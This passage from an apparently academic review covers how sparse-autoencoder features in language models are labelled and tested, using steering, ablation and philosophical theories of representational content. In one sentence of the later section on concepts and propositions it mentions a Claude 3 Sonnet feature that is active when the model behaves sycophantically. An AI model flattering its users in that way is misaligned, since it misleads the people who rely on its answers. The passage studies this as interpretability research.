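| Projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
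| Amplification | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Examples and projection | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
| Examples and amplification | 67.0 / 61.9 | 56.4 / 46.2 | 37.2 / 68.0 | 87.2 / 41.7 |
| Projection and amplification | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
| All three | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
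| All three finished labels, joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Input labels did better on the input test for every model. On the output test, labels from projection were about 7 points ahead for Gemma's residual stream, a modest gap. For Llama's residual stream, labels from activating examples scored 71.8% on the output test, well above projection (64.2%) and level with amplification (72.0%). For those features, a description of the activating text was as good a guide to steered text as a description of the promoted tokens. This result doesn't support Gur-Arieh and colleagues' claim that output labels win the output test across all models and feature types.

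Labels for neurons did badly on the output test whatever evidence the labelling model used. Labels from activating examples scored 36.9%, barely better than guessing.

Combining the evidence helped most in Gemma. For the residual stream, a labelling model given all three kinds of evidence scored 66.6% on the input test and 64.9% on the output test, 8 to 10 points above the best single kind on each. This gain suggests that the two sides of a feature sometimes give different information, but some of it may come from the length of the labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include something that activates the feature. Joining the finished labels worked less well on the input test, lowering the score for Gemma's feed-forward features from 50.4% to 31.6%, presumably because some of the test sentences then followed the output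 half of the label.

### Finding inputs from output labels

In some Gemma-2 dictionaries, up to 29% of features look dead because nothing in the corpus activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these features from Gemma-2-2B and used their effects on the output to look for inputs that would activate them. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences to match the output labels, and the researchers made another 1,450 sequences by combining tokens that the feature promoted or suppressed. They counted a feature as revived if any of these prompts activated it.

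This revived 85 feed-forward features (9.1%) and 491 residual-stream features (reported as 62%, though an even split of the sample would make it 53%). Two-token prompts, made up of the start-of-text marker and one token from the lists, produced 423 of the 576 revivals. The written sentences produced only 70.

For the revived features, downstream effects were a good guide to what activated them. This may be partly because Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens. With up to 1,600 prompts per feature, some of the successes may also be due to luck.

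### When activating tokens and promoted tokens match

Arad and colleagues compared the two sides without writing labels at all. For each feature, they took between 20 and 100 passages that strongly activate it and noted the most active token in each. Call the set of these tokens T, and the 20 tokens that projection ranks highest ℓ. Their input score is the share of T that is also in ℓ:

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

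If a feature is most active on "primary", "Primary", "secondary" and "elementary", and only the first two are among its projected tokens, its input score is 0.5. This score is compared with the output score, which measures whether amplifying the feature makes its projected tokens more likely.

A high input score shows that a label from the activating tokens and a label from projection would agree. The name is misleading, because the score does not measure how well a feature tracks its input. A feature that is reliably active on "election" and promotes "year" would score zero, even though its input would be easy to label. Feature 8827, the "hair" feature, also scores zero but might still respond to a very specific kind of phrase.

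Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features at each layer, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of both models, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between, where Liu and Deng found the strongest effects on attention, which neither score can detect. The early-layer pattern may be particular to Gemma, because Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so a feature there could track its input perfectly and still have a low input score.

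Few features scored highly on both measures, and most scored near zero on at least one. To score highly on both, a feature would have to activate on a word and then make the model say that same word next, but words seldom appear twice in a row. These scores are therefore evidence that features rarely promote the tokens that activate them, but not that features rarely have both a clear input and a clear output.

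A few features score well on both input and output. Feature 6820 at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, has an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215, and its top projected token is "contact". Steering with it makes the model write "lenses" over and over. The model seems to continue as if the previous word had been "contact", just as it wrote "school" when the "primary" feature was amplified.

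To check this more widely, Arad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to make the model produce words that go with their top projected token. Features with a high output score and a low input score had negative values on average, because they usually made the model repeat the top token. The check covered only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, but it suggests that some mismatches disappear when the output label describes what the model is responding to ("the previous word was 'contact'") as well as the words it writes.

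### Does a feature cause what its input label names?

Another way to measure disagreement is to turn a feature up and see whether the concept in its input label appears. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* was an early test of this kind on neurons in GPT-2 XL, using 300 labels that GPT-4 had written and scored at 0.8 or higher. The neurons were active on 64% of the test strings that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of −0.1 with a measure combining these two figures, so within this group a higher score did not indicate a better label.

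The causal test used tasks that depend on the labelled concept. For a neuron labelled "years", the prompt could be "The year after 2010 is". The experimenters ran this prompt but gave the neuron the activation it has on "The year after 2001 is". If the neuron carries the year to the output, the answer should change from 2011 to 2002. They found little or no effect, even for GPT-4's most confident labels. That could mean the labels were wrong, or that many neurons represent the concept together and swapping one activation isn't enough to change the answer. Dictionary features are supposed to reduce this second problem.

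AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, provides a comparable test for features. It uses published labels for features of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. An experimenter steers the model towards a labelled concept while it answers ordinary instructions, and a judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Dictionary features did poorly at first. Arad and colleagues suspected that many of them were the wrong features to steer with, so they kept only those whose output score passed a threshold.

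| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, repeated by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

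Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct compared with AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, so they cover fewer, and probably easier, concepts than the other rows.

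Their other steering test counted how many of a feature's projected tokens appeared in each steered text. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, but the test is partly circular because the output score already measures whether the feature promotes those tokens. AxBench is the fairer test because its judge looks for the concept in the published label.

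### A result in the other direction

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that input evidence can be a good guide to a feature's effects. Instead of published labels, they used the tags that Stack Exchange users give their own posts, such as "baseball". They ran posts from eleven of the site's question-and-answer forums through the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and measured, for each of about 131,000 features, the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they took the feature to be predicting the tag.

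They scored every pair of a feature and a tag with a calibrated F1 score:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, FP the number of untagged posts it picks out, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, their settings make w about 10, so each false positive counts as much as ten misses. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, filtered by Arad and colleagues' output score with a threshold of 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

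On AxBench, the resulting features came close to LoRA on several of the forums but scored below prompting. They nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, so the steered text was mostly about the labelled concept. Surprisingly, performance fell only a little when Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output-score filter, leaving only the parts of the procedure that use activations. These features mostly caused what their input labels named, although nobody had checked their effects one by one. The small loss agrees with the table, where a threshold of 0.001 also had a fairly small effect.

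The results differ from the earlier ones largely because Jørgensen and Hansen selected features differently. Arad and colleagues took random features from every layer and, on AxBench, used a fixed list of features and labels. Jørgensen and Hansen searched a whole dictionary for the features that best matched a tag, so their result is weak evidence about typical features. They also looked for topics rather than words. Text about baseball tends to stay about baseball, so a feature that recognises the topic can improve predictions by promoting it. A feature that recognises the word "primary" would not improve predictions in the same way by promoting "primary". Their threshold would also favour topics, since even the lowest setting requires a feature to be active on more than 5% of a post's tokens.

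Choosing the features seems to have mattered at least as much as improving the labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the original published labels, the features their procedure had selected still steered better than random ones. Steering strength may also account for some of the improvement, because they chose the best strength for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all.

The procedure also used some information about effects. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the weight on false alarms and the minimum number of posts by checking how well the features steered, using layer 32 and seven of the forums. They held out layer 17 and the other four forums as a check. The result therefore supports using input labels to predict effects when the match is very good and someone has calibrated the procedure against steering. It doesn't show that a high input score alone guarantees an effect.

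### Why activating text cannot fix a feature's effect

Suppose a model's output depends on two numbers,

output = x + k·y

where k is a fixed weight, and that y is 0 in every text anyone has observed. The observed outputs are then simply x.

| x | y | Output if k = 5 | Output if k = 0 | Output if k = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No amount of data of this kind can determine k. If an experimenter sets y to 1, the output rises by 5, stays the same or falls by 5, depending on the true value of k, so we can't tell even the direction of the effect from the data.

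Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version. They consider an intervention that changes an activation vector H by an amount Δ, and call its first-order effect the attribution:

α = average over prompts of [Δ · ∇F(H)]

F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and its gradient ∇F(H) gives the slope of the output in every direction. For small changes, α is very close to the actual average effect.

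Let V be the space of directions in which the observed activations vary. In the example, V is the x direction. We can add to F a term ζ·(H − H₁), where H₁ is one of the observed activations and ζ is a vector perpendicular to V. This term is zero on every observed activation, so every output, correlation and average stays the same, but the slope outside V changes by ζ. If the average change made by the intervention has any part outside V, we can give α any value, positive or negative, by choosing ζ. In the example, adding this term is the same as changing k.

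Correlation can similarly hide which coordinate affects the output. Guo and colleagues give a case in which two coordinates of H are always equal but the output depends only on the second, so the first predicts the output perfectly even though changing it alone has no effect. The frog example raised the same difficulty, because the frog's food and small, dark, moving things usually occur together.

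The proof assumes that the observer sees both activations and outputs. Activating examples usually include only text and activations, so they determine even less. But the conclusion depends on the intervention moving outside the observed variation. A very large and varied corpus might cover nearly every direction, and then the argument would not apply as it stands. Guo and colleagues used groups of at most eleven prompts, and nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the space those prompts covered. With more text, the practical problem would be that informative cases are rare. If two coordinates differ in only a handful of passages, only those passages can separate them.

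The researcher has the model's weights, so they can still find out a feature's effect by computing the gradient, which takes a single backward pass per prompt, or by running the intervention.

### The "Turkish" example

Guo and colleagues tested the difference in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital or language. For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that ranks features by how their activations correlate with the model's answers selected 39 features for this task.

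| Ablated feature | Rank of 39 | Size of the change to the activations | Probability of "Turkish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.349 |
| 102779 | 1 | 97.0 | 0.353 |
| 99439 | 23 | 24.2 | 0.403 |

Ablating the top-ranked feature removed about four times as much from the activations as ablating the other feature, but it barely changed the answer. The gradient predicted both effects closely. On a scale standardised for the task, it predicted a change of 0.012 for the top-ranked feature and 0.224 for the other, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

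This example is not typical. Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required features selected with gradients to do better, and only this case qualified. The same two features had less effect elsewhere. For "Most people in Lebanon speak", ablating feature 99439 raised the probability of "Arabic" only from 0.448 to 0.462.

The wider comparison covered single-feature ablations that changed the output, and tested whether predictions got the direction of the change right. Predictions from gradients were correct in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, against 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe was a regression of the model's output on the feature's score at the last token of the prompt.

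The rate is far below the 50% expected from guessing because the probe often predicted zero change, which Guo and colleagues count as a miss. It predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token. Probes that average over all the tokens avoid nearly all of these zeros, so they give a better estimate of how often a correlation has the wrong sign. Their predictions had the opposite sign from the gradient's for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the kind of average.

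Correlations were also poor at identifying the most influential features. Guo and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and task. In each, they measured which of the selected features had the largest steering effect per unit of change, steering each feature at a strength equal to its highest observed activation. Ranking by gradient put that feature first in 16 combinations, compared with 3 for the statistical method and 1 for the probe's coefficient. Choosing at random would be right about 3 times. But the gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. At five times the highest observed activation, its estimate was off by more than half for 65% to 74% of the features that the statistical method had selected.

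## Testing whether a feature has one effect across contexts and strengths

An output label such as "promotes 'war'" implies that the feature affects the model in the same way whenever it is active. The evidence for the label is usually an average over passages, or a few texts steered at one strength. An average can mislead because the same change to the activations can have different effects on different prompts. For this reason, Guo and colleagues calculate the gradient for each prompt before they average. If a feature raises a word's score by 2 in one passage and lowers it by 2 in another, the average is zero, and a labeller would wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect on that word.

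Averaging across contexts can also hide a feature's effect when the feature plays the same role in each context but promotes different words. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text, and in each of 50 passages it raises the score of a different word by 5. Each word's average rise is only 0.1, so none is likely to stand out in a list of promoted tokens.

### Ablating one feature in many passages

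Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much a feature's effect varies. They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each, all for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which differ in how training enforces sparsity (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka). For each feature, they took up to 64 passages in which it was active, ablated it at the last token before the answer, and recorded the change in the score of every token in the vocabulary:

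Δ = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

Both runs use the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation vector, so the reconstruction error does not affect the comparison. Ablation always subtracts some multiple of the same vector d, so if Δ points in different directions in different passages, the later layers must be responding differently.

The changes for one feature form a cloud of points, in a space with one dimension per token. Hoang and colleagues rescale each change to length 1, call the result v_i, and average the similarity over all pairs of the n passages:

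C = [sum over all pairs i ≠ k of v_i · v_k] / [n(n − 1)]

C is 1 if ablation always moves the scores in the same direction, and 0 if it affects completely different words each time. If ablation moves the scores one way in two passages and the opposite way in two others, C is −1/3, even though all four effects lie on a single line. Since a low C can have several causes, the procedure tests the effects against a series of shapes and gives the feature the first one that fits.

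| Shape | What the effects look like | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | One direction every time | C of at least 0.8 |
| Axis | One line, in both directions | At least 15% of passages on each side |
| Mixture | Two to four distinct directions | C of at least 0.7 within each group |
| Low-dimensional | Varied, but within a few dimensions | Usually, eight or fewer dimensions cover 90% of the cloud |
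| Diffuse | Spread over many dimensions | None of the shapes above fits, and the spread is wide |
| Undefined | No recognisable pattern | Nothing above fits |

They leave a feature unclassified if it has fewer than eight usable passages.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues expected the shape to depend on what the feature does. They call features value-like or pointer-like, borrowing from programming, where a value is a stored item and a pointer gives the location of one. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as a country. A pointer-like feature is tied to an operation, such as copying, and the word it operates on changes with the text.

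Their value-like task asks the model to complete "The city of Paris is located in the country of". To find the relevant features, they searched for a set that, when transferred from a prompt about Tokyo, would make the model answer "Japan" without changing facts such as the city's language and continent.

The clearest pointer-like task is copying. The model reads a string of random words that includes "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged". Later the string repeats the first five of those words, and the model has to supply "enlarged", which it can't do from knowledge of the world. Two other tasks use labels for random words and rules about made-up categories. A fourth, translation, is a hybrid because it also needs vocabulary. For these tasks the researchers kept features that were active at the final token in at least 90% of the examples, across nearly all the prompt types.

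The selected features did affect performance. In the labelling task, ablating nine of them together from the TopK dictionary cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Ablating the selected features reduced accuracy more in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary, although for copying with the ReLU dictionary the drop was only 4.3 percentage points.

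The table gives the share of classified features with each shape. The pointer-like column includes translation and counts a feature once for each task and dictionary that selected it.

| | Pointer-like, all dictionaries | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features classified | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
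| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Low-dimensional | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Ray | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Axis or mixture | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Of the 10,632 features that Hoang and colleagues could classify, only 25 had the single stable direction, or ray, that an ordinary output label assumes. Another 8,750 value-like features had too little evidence to classify. Value-like features had low-dimensional effects far more often than pointer-like ones, but were no more likely to have rays.

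The test for a ray is much stricter than a labeller needs, so these results don't show that nearly all output labels are wrong. The test gives equal weight to every token in Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000. Suppose ablating a feature always lowers the score of "France" by 3 and shifts every other token by about 0.02 in a way that varies from passage to passage. The squared length of the steady part is 9 and that of the varying part is about 102, so C is about 0.08. The test would count the feature as inconsistent, although "promotes 'France'" would be a good label.

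The two groups of features are also hard to compare because the researchers selected them by different methods. For one question about countries, their search selected 12,900 of the ReLU dictionary's features, about a fifth, and many of those may have little to do with countries. All the results come from one layer of one small model.

Still, the pointer-like result is roughly what a copying operation should produce. A label for such a feature has to name the operation, such as "repeats the word that followed this phrase earlier", because the promoted words would change with every passage.

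### Contexts that expose a wrong label

A feature can have a consistent effect across contexts while its label fits only some of them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature in Llama-3.1-8B with the published label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". Suppressing it on a prompt about chemical experiments stopped the model from mentioning protective glasses, as the label predicts, but on a prompt about photography it stopped the model from using the word "exposure" for a camera setting. The feature probably concerns the word "exposure" in any sense, so testing only laboratory prompts would have seemed to confirm the wrong label.

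Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", is active on the letters "coff". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral led the model to write "casket" instead of "coffin". Features in two other layers have the same label, but steering with them had different effects.

A feature's effect can depend on steering strength as much as on context. Steering a tennis feature with a coefficient of 1 made the model complete "My favorite sport is" with soccer instead of its usual baseball. At a coefficient of 2, it wrote about tennis. A label of "tennis" would fail at a coefficient of 1 and pass at 2. Ronge and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate problems, so the cases don't show how common the problems are.

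### The steering grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen propose testing a feature on a grid that varies the steering strength and what the experimenter steers with: the feature alone, several related features together, or a random direction that changes the activation vector by the same amount. Experimenters usually check a label by steering one feature at one strength, which covers one cell of the grid.

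Their main example is feature 26221 in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, which they labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its strongest examples included statements that an AI has no personal thoughts or emotions. They asked the model eight questions about its nature, such as whether it is sentient, and collected 12 answers to each at every strength, meaning the length of the vector they added at each token.

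| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the feature's function were to produce disclaimers, strengthening it should keep the disclaimer rate high. But many answers at +500 adopt a contemplative voice, with lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes how the feature behaves near its usual strength, but not what the direction does at strengths further from it.

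Two comparison features show how to read such a curve. Feature 22082, labelled as being about humans creating art, made philosophical vocabulary steadily more common as its strength increased, apart from a small dip at the top. For feature 2932, labelled "metaphysical questions", the rate rose and then fell, as it did for the disclaimers. But at +1000, where the rate collapsed, 88.9% of the texts were loops or nonsense, so the fall meant only that the model had stopped producing sensible text.

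The disclaimer feature has a milder version of this problem. At +500, the variety of words was 46% of normal, and only 12 of the 96 answers were free of recycled phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The voice does change, but the change is fully coherent only in a minority of answers. The strength is also probably far outside the feature's natural range, since no feature's average activation differed by more than about 32 between introspective and procedural answers.

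The original label may have been poor. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen wrote it from the model's answers to introspective questions rather than from a broad corpus. When they gave the same examples to fresh copies of Claude Opus 4.7, the copies wrote labels describing introspective reflection, although half of the examples open with a disclaimer. "Introspective reflection" predicts the contemplative voice quite well. When Claude worked from the steered texts, it wrote that the feature applies a contemplative framing to any topic, which the introspective examples could not have revealed.

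The Gemma case is cleaner. Feature 3997 in Gemma-2-2B-it has a similar label. With steering at −200, all 36 answers were written in the first person plural, compared with 5.6% without steering. One answer refers to "our ability to generate human-like text". Word variety was 98% of normal, and 88.9% of the answers had no recycled phrases.

However, this is weaker evidence against the label, because a disclaimer label predicts that disclaimers will fall when the feature is turned down, and they fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. At least 61% of the answers must have contained both a disclaimer and the "we" voice, so the new voice mostly appeared alongside the disclaimers rather than replacing them. The feature also never reaches this setting by itself, because its activation cannot go below zero.

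Nobody knows how many features change in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen generated 12,000 texts to test the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished introspective answers, using a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, but steering it produced only repeated words separated by commas. The rule also missed the disclaimer feature, partly because it rejected any text that scored as more than twice as surprising as normal under the unsteered model. Repeated phrases are easier to predict than a new voice, so this kind of test favours broken text over the effect it is meant to detect.

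### Features that matter only together

Testing features one at a time can miss a function that several of them share. At a strength of −500, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen corrupted Qwen's recipes only when they suppressed three features at once: the disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". The recipes kept a normal layout but had invented codes in place of ingredients and steps.

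But three pushes of 500 in nearly perpendicular directions add up to one push of about 955, so the joint test also disturbed the model more. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared conditions that disturbed the activation vector by about the same amount and counted the answers containing placeholder codes.

| What they pushed | Strength | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|
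| The three related features | −500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone | −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions | −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | −500 each | 0 of 360 |

The random directions show that a push of this size doesn't always produce placeholder text. They also reduced the variety of words to 65% of normal, but most of the recipes still contained tomato or olive oil. The unrelated sets often did more damage of other kinds, with up to 54% of answers looping or breaking off.

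The evidence that the three features matter only together is weaker. The 95% intervals for three features (4.8% to 18.7%) and for one (0.2% to 6.0%) overlap slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suppressing a set of three features damaged 20.8% of the answers to ordinary tasks, and suppressing one feature equally hard damaged 12.5%. With 24 answers in each group, that difference could easily be chance. In Gemma, three features at +200 broke 58.3% of such answers, and one feature at +200 broke none. The single feature broke 38.9% at +400, which is a slightly larger push than the three features combined at +200.

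Pushing a feature far below zero also differs from removing it, so we can learn little from these results about what the model needs in ordinary use. Hoang and colleagues' joint ablations are better evidence that a small group of features performs a function, because the ablations only set activations to zero. However, Hoang and colleagues didn't test whether each feature in the group was necessary.

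### A checklist for output labels

Before accepting an output label, a labeller could run the following tests.

- Ablate the feature in at least 32 passages of different kinds. Hoang and colleagues treat results from fewer as exploratory. Include passages where the right next word differs, or a copying feature may look like a feature for one word.
- Look for contexts where the label and its nearest rival predict different things, such as photography for "exposure to hazards". If steering is the main test, vary the kind of prompt too. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses four prompts about the assistant's identity, four role-plays and four stories, with 72 texts per feature.
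- Record how much the effect varies as well as its average. A label with several clauses may be right if the effects fall into a few groups.
- Steer at several strengths in both directions, scaled to the feature's own peak activation, and mark which settings ordinary text can reach. A fixed range can be too narrow. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests nine strengths from 0 to 20, and the share of features whose response fell outside that range went from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9B model to 46% at layer 36.
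- At every strength, read some of the texts and measure the variety of words. Discard a result if the apparent effect appears only where the text breaks down.
- Ablate the feature together with others that have similar labels or effects, and compare the result with ablating unrelated features of similar activity.
- Repeat any steering result with random directions of the same length. If those produce the same change, it says nothing about the feature.

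Each ablation needs only one extra run of the model per passage. The steered texts take more work, so a labeller with thousands of features could reserve them for labels that someone intends to rely on.

### What consumer semantics can say about a feature with no single effect

In Papineau's version of the consumer rule, a state's content is the condition under which the response to it succeeds, and that response can vary. A vervet that hears the eagle call might run for a bush in one place and stay put in another, but the call would still mean "eagle" if an eagle's presence made each response sensible. So varied effects don't show that a feature lacks a single content.

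The copying feature promotes a different word each time, but one condition could make all the promotions succeed, namely that the current phrase occurred earlier and will be followed by the same word as before. A label based on this condition would describe a relation between parts of the text. A consumer theorist could also read the feature as an instruction to find the earlier phrase and copy the word that followed it. On that reading, the feature has a condition for being carried out but no truth condition.

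The effects may also look more uniform when measured closer to the feature. Papineau allows for consumers whose job is to build further representations, as when one part of the visual system detects edges and another uses them to represent whole objects. The edge detector's content depends on how the object system uses it, even if the animal's final behaviour varies. Hoang and colleagues measured effects only on the final token scores, and they acknowledge that an effect could be simple just after layer 12 and spread out later. If a copying feature always makes the same attention heads look back to the same kind of place, a consumer theorist can base the feature's content on that stable response.

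The feature may also have a function but represent nothing, as a heart does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates what makes a state a representation at all from what gives it its particular content. Many philosophers think that a state can represent only if it can misrepresent, which suggests testing the copying feature on passages where it is active but the phrase has not occurred before. If the later layers still promote copying there, and the prediction gets worse as a result, the feature has misrepresented the text. If its activity there makes no difference, the case for content is weaker.

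The feature may also be too small a unit to have content by itself. Looking for a part's most immediate job, as Papineau does, requires a sensible division into parts. Dictionary features are divided by the autoencoder, and the absorbed "S" feature showed that its divisions can differ from the model's. If later layers respond only to the combined contribution of three features, the consumer rule gives a content to the combination, and one of the three has no more meaning by itself than the letters "bri" have in "bridge".

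A weak effect from ablating one feature is not enough to support this last reading, because a feature with no function would give the same result. Ablating the whole group must also have a large effect, while ablating matched groups or smaller subsets of the group must have little effect. If ablating one subset produces the whole effect, the label belongs to that subset.

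## How a change of label changes the belief attributed

A label that passes such tests is usually a noun phrase, such as "competition in business" or "deception", which is not a claim that can be believed. People who use a feature to say what a model believes have turned the phrase into a claim and assumed that the model accepts it. A different label for the same feature leads to a different claim, or sometimes to none.

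### Concept, proposition and attitude

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes three things that a label tends to conflate. A concept is a building block of thought, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "large". A proposition combines concepts into something true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large". An attitude is a stance toward a proposition, such as belief, desire, credence (degree of belief), intention or supposition.

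Inferring a belief from active concepts can go wrong in identifying either the proposition or the system's attitude toward it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is clear, the attitude may not be. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, and a system might merely suppose that there is a war to work out what would follow.

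Most features correspond only to concepts. Chalmers allows that some, such as the Claude 3 Sonnet feature for unsafe code, may correspond to propositions. But a dictionary can't have a feature for every proposition, so a model needs some way of binding concepts together. Feng and colleagues, whose work Chalmers discusses, trained probes to detect which name a model had tied to which country, and so recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Two active features labelled "Greg" and "Italy" would not show that he lives there, since the text might be about Greg's cousin in Italy.

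Some features may not be concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model is being sycophantic. As Chalmers points out, one can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept. The feature may therefore mark sycophantic behaviour without any thought about sycophancy.

Belief in the everyday sense requires still more. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that internal representations are not enough, because nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They think the behaviour of language models in games suggests such dispositions but doesn't settle the matter. Chalmers avoids the dispute about minds by proposing a thinner notion, in which even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

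The thin sense is enough for most questions about labels, but a feature's activation is at most a momentary judgement. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep, and a standing belief of this kind would have to be in the model's weights.

### What activation and intervention each support

Chalmers sorts theories of content by two principles. On the information principle, a state represents X when it correlates with X under the relevant conditions, possibly those of training. On the use principle, a state represents X, roughly, when it drives processing and behaviour directed at X. Researchers who look for what activates a unit rely on the information principle, and those who change the unit and watch the output rely on the use principle.

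Causal tracing, a method for locating facts inside a model, relies almost entirely on downstream effects. Researchers give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupt its activations for the tower's name so that it no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the original activations a few at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. They can also edit the layer they find so that the model puts the tower in Rome and advises visitors to fly there. But the edited model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". Someone who tested only the first prompt would probably say that the model now believes the tower is in Rome, but a person with that belief could complete the second prompt too.

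Probing attributes beliefs mainly by the information that activations carry. Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in Othello, then trained classifiers to read the state of each square from the network's activations. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the classifiers were wrong 1.7% of the time. The researchers then changed the activations from the pattern for a black piece on a square to the pattern for a white one, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Here the information in the activations and their effect on the network's moves support attributing the same proposition to the network, which is why Chalmers thinks the case for a real attitude is stronger.

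Information seems to work well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves open which of several contents is the right one. Chalmers reports that theories increasingly appeal to both. A person labelling features can't always rely on both, because they may support different propositions.

### Describing and directing

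A state can resemble a belief or an instruction, depending on its direction of fit, which determines whether the state or the world is at fault when the two don't match. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which the same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If eggs are on the list but not in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake if it is a shopping list, and the list is wrong if it is an inventory.

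On Millikan's account, a state is directive if its function is to guide the systems that use it to bring about its content, as a blueprint or a desire does. A descriptive state's content must already be true for those systems to succeed by using it. For example, my belief that there is an umbrella in the closet will help keep me dry only if the umbrella is there.

Some states both describe the world and direct action. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. With a food call, a hen tells her chicks that there is food here and that they should come and eat. The call leads straight to the action, without the chicks forming a belief about food, consulting their desire to eat and drawing a conclusion. A belief has no use by itself, so an animal must be capable of some inference to have one.

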